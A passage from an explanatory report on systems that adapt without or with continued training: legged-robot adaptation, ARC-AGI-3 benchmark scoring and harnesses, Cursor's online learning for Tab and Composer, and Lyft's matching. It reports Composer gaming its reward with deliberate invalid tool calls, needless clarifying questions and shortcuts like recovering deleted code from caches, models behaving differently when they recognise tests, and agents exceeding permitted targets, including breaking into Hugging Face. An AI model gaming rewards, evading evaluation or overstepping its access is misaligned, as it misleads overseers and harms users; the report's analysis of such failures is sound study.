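The bottom row shows the risk of depending on an estimate. Without the module, the policy trained to use z did worse than the robust policy, which never had such information. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) extended the method to a two-legged robot in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*. They likewise warn that a policy that expects perfect estimates may perform poorly when it gets imperfect ones. Some errors come from confusing one condition with another. According to *SplitAdapter* (2026), a paper on humanoids that carry boxes, earlier methods can mix up the load with other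 differences between the simulated robot and the real one.

Making a robot more robust can reduce its performance. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a robot trained in randomised simulation trotted at no more than 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 without randomisation. Some policies also became robust to long control delays that the real robot did not have, and performed worse in other respects.

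How much adaptation helps depends on the task. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) found that robust policies were good enough for simple skills such as stepping on the spot. For a fast pacing gait, adaptive policies passed a performance threshold in 50% of test environments, compared with 38% for the robust policy. The real robot tended to fall when it used robust policies for more dynamic skills. However, the adaptation method needed several minutes of data from each new setting, so it could not have helped a robot recover from a slip.

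The evidence that Rapid Motor Adaptation outperforms a robust policy comes from simulation, because Kumar and colleagues did not run the robust policy on the real robot. A robust policy seems better for slow walking on known floors, since its testers have fewer hidden quantities to account for. Adaptation is more useful when no single gait suits all the conditions.

### Longer memories and damaged bodies

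Kumar and colleagues chose a half-second history, which was already short at the time. The controller in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) used two seconds. Longer memory helped it climb higher steps, and disturbances pushed it off course 35.5% less than they pushed a version with 20 milliseconds of memory. On even slopes, memory made little difference.

Researchers have since applied the approach to damaged robots. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes earlier work by Cully and colleagues in which a damaged robot searched a set of precomputed behaviours for one that still worked. Newer systems train with simulated faults and infer the fault while walking.

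*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 68 kg robot that loses power in one motor. The researchers compared histories of one to seven sensor readings, taken 50 times a second, and found that a single past reading gave most of the benefit. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs and ramps after a motor failed, and often switched to walking on three legs when the fault was in a knee. The simulated policy also received the height of the ground around the robot's feet. The real robot lacked this information, so the researchers tested it only on flat ground.

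Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, estimate physical quantities directly, such as the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk. After a sudden change, the estimates settle within about 0.4 seconds. An engineer can compare an estimated mass with the reading on a scale, which is impossible with eight compressed numbers that have no units. The researchers ran ten trials in each condition on a real 15.7 kg robot, with these results:

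| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal joint range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One leg limited to 30% | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Adaptation clearly helped, but the robot still failed half its trials with the heavier load. The comparison also favours adaptation, because the policy without adaptation received a false description of the robot as undamaged and unloaded, which a robust policy would not have received.

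Of the controllers in this section, LocoFormer, from the company Skild AI, has the longest memory and covers the widest range of bodies. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained it on a huge variety of randomly generated robots, with two or four legs and with or without wheels. It adapts using up to about 18 seconds of history, much as a language model picks up a task from its prompt.

The researchers tested the policy in simulation on ten robots it had not trained on. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 initially and 0.98 after five seconds of adaptation, while policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A version with about a second of memory averaged 0.78, even though it received a description of each robot's body.

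On real hardware, a four-legged robot with a locked knee learned to walk on its other three legs in two to three seconds. Researchers cut off the lower legs of another robot, which stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it learned to move forward with large swings of the thigh. A robot on two legs without ankle motors fell at first but walked stably on its third attempt, because its memory of the earlier falls carried over. These demonstrations came without reported failure rates, so they don't show how often the controller succeeds.

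### What fixed weights do for a tester

Fixed weights prevent a policy from changing faster than anyone can test it. An engineer can archive the program, confirm that every robot in a fleet runs the same copy, and pool the test results. After an accident, investigators can run the archived program on the recorded sensor data to check which commands it would produce. If a tester finds a sequence of conditions that makes the robot fall, that sequence remains a valid test until the developer changes the program.

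However, the program's action depends on its recent history as well as its current readings. Suppose a tester has ten terrains. Testing each one separately gives ten cases, but if the response can depend on the last three terrains, there are 10³ = 1,000 sequences to test. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 300 failure-free trials per case, or 3,000 trials for the single terrains and 300,000 for the sequences. At a minute per trial, one robot would need 50 hours for the single terrains and about 208 days for the sequences.

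The number of cases to test grows with the length of the memory. If a robot with half a second of memory spends at least that long on each terrain, its history covers at most two terrains, so 100 ordered pairs are enough to test the estimates. With 18 seconds of memory and three seconds on each terrain, the history covers six terrains, which gives a million possible sequences. LocoFormer's memory persists after a fall, so a tester has to erase it between trials to keep them independent.

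Testers can draw sequences at random from those that occur in use instead of trying every one. The 3/p rule then applies to the overall failure rate, however many sequences are possible. However, the robot could still fall every time a particular rare sequence occurs.

### Finding the sequences that topple a robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, 2024) found such sequences by training a second network to topple a simulated robot. They first attacked a simple walking policy with no memory. Standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The second network, limited to the same forces, toppled the robot every time by choosing the timing and direction of its pushes. The order of the pushes mattered even though the policy had no memory, because the robot was still moving from one push when the next came.

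People were much worse at finding these weaknesses. 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

The researchers then attacked a much stronger policy with memory, which had been part of a winning entry in an underground robotics competition. Their attacks could use misleading walking commands, small errors in the robot's sense of its own tilt, and light forces on its feet. None of these could topple the robot alone, but any two together could. A sequence of commands and tilt errors of up to 3 degrees destabilised the real robot, while errors of up to 2 degrees did not. Ordinary tilt errors reached almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor, so testing one condition at a time would have missed a realistic danger.

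A policy trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than one trained without them, but the attacking network still toppled it. Further training on the attacks the network found helped more, and the policy then withstood new attacks with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. That result covers only attacks the network found. As *ContractionPPO* (2026) points out, learned walking policies generally lack formal guarantees of stability, unlike the adaptive flight controllers whose errors engineers can bound.

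### Beyond the simulated range

The training range is a poor guide to where a robot will fail. Kumar and colleagues trained their robot with loads of up to 6 kg, yet it carried 12 kg. It also walked on stairs, vegetation and sinking ground, none of which were in the simulation. A likely reason for its success is that soft sand and a familiar simulated condition can require the same response, even if the module cannot distinguish them. By contrast, Li and colleagues' robot failed in half its trials with a 5 kg load, although its training range extended to 7 kg.

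Widening the range is not a simple fix, because the policy then has to cope with more conditions at once. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) says that success is "highly dependent" on choosing the right range, and that most successful projects used real-world data to choose it. A learned simulator can also mislead testers. In one comparison in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a neural network simulator predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator.

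A robot can also detect unfamiliar inputs and stop relying on them. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a safeguard for a robot with a depth camera. One network uses the camera's images to estimate the shape of the ground and how uncertain that estimate is. When the images look unreliable, a learned gate blocks the visual estimate, and the robot walks using only what it senses from its joints and body.

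In simulation, the researchers severely corrupted the images and ran 100 episodes on each of five terrains. The robot crossed each terrain in 95% to 100% of episodes. Without the gate and the uncertainty estimate, its success rate was 73% to 96%, and without training to walk blind, it never succeeded. Most of the protection therefore came from being able to fall back on a safe behaviour, walking blind. The tests left out gaps and high platforms because a robot that cannot see them cannot prepare to jump.

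The gate estimates how reliable the images are with a score between 0 and 1, but whether it is open also depends on earlier scores. An open gate closes when the score falls below 0.5, while a closed gate reopens only at 0.8, which keeps it from switching rapidly. At a score of 0.6, the robot may be using the images or walking by feel, so a tester has to check that score both as it drops from above 0.8 and as it rises from below 0.5.

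## Frontier models learning unfamiliar games

Walking robots infer the kinds of physical conditions that their designers varied in training. Some large language models can work out the rules of an unexplained game, also without any change to their weights. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of this ability using 135 small video games. The foundation runs the test on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In this section, a sample is one action in a game.

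### One game and the people who played it

Every game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player knows which actions are available but gets no instructions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

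In the game ls20, the player moves through a maze. Stepping on a switch changes an icon elsewhere on the screen, according to Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). A player who watches only the area around the switch may conclude that it does nothing. The opening level gives the player three lives, and random play would win it about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

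About ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. To set the human baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they took and picks the upper median, which is third place when four or five people finish. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player, which gave luck too much influence.

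ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. But individual testers often failed. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, testers solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 finished all seven levels. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average tester scored about 48% on the benchmark's scale. A score near 100% is therefore well above a typical person's.

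### Working out a score

Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the agent takes. The level score is

S = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Only actions count, so reasoning between them is free. The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average that favours later levels:

E = (1S₁ + 2S₂ + … + nSₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

E also cannot exceed the finished levels' share of the total weight. The final result is E averaged over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels.

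| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.17, and dividing by 15 gives a score of 34.5%. The cap for four finished levels is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it has no effect here.

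Very different learners can get similar scores. An agent that finished every level with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, while one that matched people on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 20%. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent would need to know which kind of learner it is.

### How a model learns with fixed weights

An agent can learn a game by updating its weights as it plays. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025, used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the image on the screen.

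A frontier model's weights stay fixed during play. Its next action depends on the record of the session so far:

aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

where o is what the model observes, a is an action and π is the policy. Suppose the model presses the first key and a marker moves up. The record now contains that result, so on the next turn the model can infer that the key means "up". Each further result rules out some explanations of the game. If someone deletes the record, the model has to start again, unless it stored notes for later sessions.

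Researchers have deliberately trained networks to learn this way, a method called in-context reinforcement learning. In Algorithm Distillation (2022), Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its attempts from first to last as it improved. They then trained a separate network to predict the next action in these histories. To predict well, the network had to reproduce the improvement as well as the final skill. It then got better from one attempt to the next on new tasks, even though its weights were frozen.

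In 2023, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train an agent, AdA, on a vast range of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, so exploring on an early attempt could lead to more reward on later ones. It adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether frontier models learned to explore in the same way. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before they act and that they retain this reasoning throughout a conversation. The retained reasoning resembles AdA's memory, but it doesn't establish that training included repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. A model might instead work out the rules with general reasoning skills learned from text and code.

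Developers may also have trained models on similar puzzles. In a test on an earlier ARC benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to the correct colours, although its prompt did not mention the benchmark or the colour code. The ARC-AGI-3 paper presents this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A developer can generate millions of such puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that it has less to learn during the test. To make this harder, the foundation designed the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to be unlike the public ones.

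In either case, the model needs few samples in a session partly because its training used so many. Fifty frames contain about 200,000 cells, which OpenAI's models read as roughly one token each (a token is the unit of text a language model processes). Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, some 70 million times as many. Like the cleaning robot that knew only two kinds of floor, a model may learn quickly only where its training prepared it, and outsiders cannot easily check where that is.

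### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

A model needs software, called a harness, to send it each frame and pass its chosen action to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The table shows how scores with this harness rose on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
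| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The score for Opus 5 comes from a single reasoning setting, because, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains, there was little time for testing. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings and also tried it with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

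| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

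With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people. ARC Prize observes that once a frontier model has learned a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. An average score can therefore hide a split between games the model has learned and those it hasn't.

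The 99.9% figure is also the best of six results. Even finishing all 55 games would support only the claim that Astra fails on less than about 5% of similar games.

### What the harness lets a model remember

The Standard harness keeps the frames and the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. *When the harness decides success* (2026) explains that the harness also drops the oldest turns when the record grows too long. OpenAI put the limit at 175,000 characters in July. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the record holds at most 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of the game vc33. At that pace, the model would lose its first moves before it finished the level, and any rule it had learned from them would remain only in its visible notes.

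The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and manages long conversations by compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter summary. When OpenAI made the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that the changes help.

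According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. The Standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. To predict what a product will do, an assessor should test it with the product's own settings. OpenAI says these include retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

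Strictly speaking, the same weights in two harnesses make two policies, because the harness determines which part of the history reaches the model. How the harness presents the current frame also matters. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in different formats. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as raw numbers. It completed the level in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the scene and could run code. This was a single trial, so it shows that format can matter but not how much it usually does.

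A harness that works on one game may do nothing for another. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, self-reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the company's harness.

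The most recent result comes from a competition that limits entries to one graphics card and nine hours, with no internet connection. Banwait reports scoring 16.53 on the competition's hidden games with a freely available model, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first milestone.

Giving a model tools changes the system further. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. An assessor who tested the model without tools would not have seen these programs, so such a test can understate what a customer's system will do, even if the weights are unchanged.

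Memory settings matter less for some other tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that two models with very large contexts performed about the same regardless of how early compaction began. But removing reasoning and having a smaller model write the summaries lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research.

Compaction can also make a system less safe, because a summary may leave out a constraint that the user set. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measures how much of a constraint's effect survives. Suppose a model complies 20% of the time without the constraint, 100% when it is stated after compaction, and 36% when the model has only the summary. The effective retention is (36 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 20%. In a controlled test of three models, effective retention ranged from 12.8% to 27.6%, even though all three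 complied more than 98% of the time when the constraint was stated after compaction. A designer can therefore protect a safety constraint by keeping it outside the text that the harness summarises.

### What the score leaves out

The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that an agent that takes fewer actions is exposed to fewer hazards, but as with the robot arms, the danger of each action matters too. Suppose a level has a baseline of 10 actions. A careful agent checks for traps and always finishes in 14, which scores 51%. A reckless agent finishes in 10 nine times out of ten. Otherwise it loses a life, starts again and takes 20 in total. Its average score is

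0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 25% = 92.5%

Lives, resets and an undo key limit the consequences of mistakes in a game, and the score has no separate penalty for actions that would be irreversible elsewhere. If the same agents were inserting memory cards with a robot arm, the reckless one might break one card in ten.

The scoring also rewards exploits. In the paper's example, an agent finds a way to finish a 20-action level in two actions. The cap limits the agent's score to 115%, still more than it would get for matching the human baseline. In a workplace, such a shortcut might be reward hacking.

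ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. Deterministic rules let an agent learn the result of an action in a given state from one observation, whereas a single reading from a noisy sensor is much weaker evidence.

The benchmark also doesn't test restraint. The agent has to infer a goal and pursue it, with no instructions to leave anything alone. OpenAI tested restraint separately after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Even if a model had no violations in 100 cases, its true violation rate could still be about 3%. Astra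 learned faster and showed more restraint in these tests, but a developer's comparison of two of its own models cannot show that the two qualities are correlated.

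## Deployed services that learn from their users

Some companies keep training a product after release, using their customers' behaviour as the signal, whereas a frontier model that works out a game keeps its weights fixed while it plays. The software company Cursor has retrained its coding tools this way several times a day, and the ride-hailing company Lyft has continuously trained the system that matches drivers to riders. Both have far more data than any robot laboratory, and most of their mistakes do little harm. In this section, a sample is one recorded outcome, such as a programmer's response to a suggestion or the result of a match.

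### When Tab should make a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

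0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximises its reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

In 2022, GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a small separate model to decide whether to show a suggestion, according to an outside programmer's analysis that Jain cites. The model scored each situation on 11 features, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. A tester could examine such a filter on its own. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions. This lets the decision draw on everything the model has learned about code, but the decision is spread through the model's weights rather than made by a separate filter.

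Cursor's learning rule needs fresh samples from the current policy, which it can get only by releasing each new version to users. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a version in use for two hours would handle about 33 million. If those requests were independent and none failed, the 3/p rule would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 11 million, whereas the robot arms had 30 test trials. But the claim would cover only failures that appear in Cursor's records, and a suggestion that contains a security hole is recorded as a success if the programmer accepts it.

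Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49.

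### One five-hour cycle of Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor updated it from users' responses as often as every five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, which produces billions of tokens of interaction.
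2. Cursor's software records how users respond and converts the responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes.
3. The training program calculates a change to all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its regression tests, which check that an update has not made the model worse. They include CursorBench, the company's own set of coding tasks.
5. If there is no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

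Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is updating. Data from earlier versions would make training harder and increase the risk of strengthening a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the results with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes. Jackson and colleagues report these changes for Composer 1.5:

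| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports independent results for a later version's coding ability, speed and cost, but these results don't isolate the effect of learning from users.

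Other kinds of training probably contributed more than learning from users. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench after further pretraining and reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that learning from users can't create a model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad model and give feedback on it. In a simulation, the model can also attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, while a real user gives it only one attempt.

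### Two reward hacks

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

To see how discarding data can have this effect, suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. Honest attempts then earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, other responses become more likely, including broken calls. Broken calls are discarded before they reach the training program, so they are never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

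The other hack was to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits, which Composer learned because it received no penalty for code it did not write. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, asking scores better on average than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being good. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share. They have not published the new formula, but a small penalty for each question would have this kind of effect. In the example, a penalty of 0.4 would lower the threshold for editing from 50% to 30%.

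Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But an unnecessary question from Composer delays a programmer who has asked for a change, and Composer's reward did not penalize that delay.

The question-asking hack could improve one of the measures in the A/B test. Suppose Composer edits code in response to 100 requests and 70 of the edits stay in the codebase. If it instead asks questions on the 20 riskiest requests, where 8 edits would have stayed, then 62 of the remaining 80 edits stay. The share of edits that stay rises from 70% to 77.5%, although users get fewer useful edits. An assessor therefore needs to see how often the agent edits as well as how often its edits stay.

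### What a regression suite can miss

CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. It would detect a large loss of coding skill but might miss the broken-call hack. Composer made broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed anyway, so they would barely lower its score. If Composer failed the hardest 10% of tasks this way and would otherwise have solved a fifth of them, its score would fall by only two percentage points.

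Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose each update makes Composer 0.2% worse. On a suite of 1,000 tasks with a 60% success rate, this lowers the score by about 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by 1.5 points. Cursor would see no significant regression from the previous version and release the update. With a release every five hours, Composer would go through 144 updates in 30 days and lose a quarter of its performance. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would catch this.

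A test can also miss the opposite of the failure it checks for. Cursor separately tested whether Composer 2 edits code when it should only answer a question, but a model that had stopped editing altogether would pass. CursorBench would probably expose that model, because its tasks require a median of 181 changed lines. However, Cassano says that Cursor's models sometimes recognise an artificial environment and behave differently in it. A bad habit could then appear only with real customers.

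Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each of which would need its own evaluation.

### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that learning from users increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to reward calculation. They also argue that hacks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, where cheating just earns a higher score. Each hack "essentially becomes a bug report", they argue, because people trying to finish their work notice that something is wrong.

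For some of Composer 2.5's simulated training tasks, Cursor had an AI agent delete features from working software, then trained the model to rebuild them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these hacks with AI-based monitoring tools. Real tasks rule out this kind of shortcut, because a customer who wants a new feature has no deleted copy for the model to find.

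The two hacks in production are evidence against the rest of the claim. Users' frustration with broken tool calls could not correct the model, because Cursor threw those examples away. Engineers found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is correct, but a reward hack occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

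User feedback can also come too early to reveal a fault. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit that causes a bug a month later will probably count as a success when the weights change. If users can't see a fault within that hour, training can even favour code that merely looks right. Users provide a useful additional check, but any hack can harm customers until somebody notices it.

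### How Lyft's matching system changes its own environment

Lyft's matching system changes the market it learns from. For example, sending a driver from the centre to the airport changes how many drivers are available in each place for later matches. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system accounts for this.

The system estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours, a quantity called the driver value. In the researchers' example, two drivers start in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before logging off and the other earns $150, so the driver value there is their average, $225. If a trip to San Francisco pays $45 and the driver value on arrival is $200, the match is worth $45 + $200 − $225 = $20, ignoring cancellations and travel time. A $30 trip to an area where the driver value is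 also $225 would be worth $30, so it is the better match despite its lower fare.

Every few seconds, the system gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the matches with the highest total worth. It then updates the values:

V ← V + α(r + γᵈV′ − V)

Here V is the value at the start of the trip, V′ the value at its destination, r the fare, d the trip's duration and γ a discount factor. The update has the same form as the cleaning robot's averaging rule, and α again sets the balance between speed and steadiness. While a driver waits without a passenger, the location's value slowly falls.

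The driver values in Lyft's system change with the market, whereas earlier systems learned them from historical data and left them fixed for perhaps a week. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, Lyft's driver values rose above the previous week's level, then came back down several days later.

Lyft limited what the system could learn. The system calculates each driver value as a weighted sum of factors such as area, time of day and vehicle type, and only the values of the factors change. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep networks not transparent enough for such an important system. Engineers can draw the driver values on a map and check whether they make sense, much as they can inspect Neural-Fly's coefficients.

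### Switchback experiments

Lyft couldn't measure the benefit with an ordinary A/B test, because all riders share the same drivers. Suppose 10% of requests go unfilled under the old method and 8% under the new one. If Lyft used the new method for half the riders, the new method would spread drivers better for everyone. Both groups might then have 9% of their requests go unfilled, and the test would show no difference.

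In a switchback experiment, a whole region alternates between the two methods. Azagirre and colleagues give a simplified design with one-hour periods. Lyft chooses at random which method runs in one period and uses the other in the next. In the second week, it reverses the whole schedule, so that each method runs once in each hourly slot of the week, such as Monday at 8 a.m. Every region has its own random schedule. Analysts discard the data from just before and just after each switch.

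One-hour periods were too short for Lyft's experiment, because most measures took two to three hours to settle after Lyft switched on the new method. The system could move drivers only by giving them trips, so the periods had to be longer than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour periods, so the experiment took much longer.

Lyft ran the experiment across its markets in 2021. Requests left without a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated that the system would bring in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, and adopted it everywhere in 2021.

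The driver values kept changing during the experiment, so it tested the learning rule. That makes it more relevant to future use than a test of one fixed set of values. However, the results come from a pandemic year with unusual shortages of drivers. Switching every few hours also can't reveal slow effects, such as drivers gradually changing when and where they work.

### The argument that learning should never stop

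Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab and Lyft in support of their position paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The world is more complex than any agent can represent, or than it can learn in the time available. No policy within its reach is therefore best in every situation.
2. Conditions change after release. The agent's actions alter its environment, equipment wears out, people revise their goals, and new situations appear.
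3. The agent still receives a trustworthy reward.
4. An agent that stops learning therefore gives up reward it could have earned, so the best agent never stops.

"Best" here means the highest-performing of the policies that a particular learning rule can reach. The conclusion is therefore about reward, and an agent that is best in this sense may still be very hard to verify.

An agent that keeps learning will outperform a frozen one only if conditions change enough to outweigh the noise that learning adds. With the small step size, the cleaning robot's estimate fluctuated by about 0.16σ even on an unchanging floor. A frozen estimate that started out correct would be more accurate until the floor had changed by at least that much.

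### The rusting pendulum

Behdin and colleagues use a simulated pendulum to show how a frozen policy's performance decays. The agent must swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there by choosing among seven levels of torque. In one version, friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of time, as if the joint were rusting.

One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps, with no resets. The researchers saved copies of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran them without further updates. The frozen copies eventually did as well as the learning agent on the ordinary pendulum. They failed on the rusting pendulum as friction increased, because they had not learned the larger torques it required, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared over 30 independent runs.

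The experiment shows that freezing a policy can be harmful, but the size of the harm depends on the chosen schedule. If friction grows exactly with the square of time, the first 30,000 steps add 1.4% of the final friction, while the last 30,000 add 23%. Saving a new copy every 10,000 steps near the end would reduce the increase over the last interval to 8%. Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

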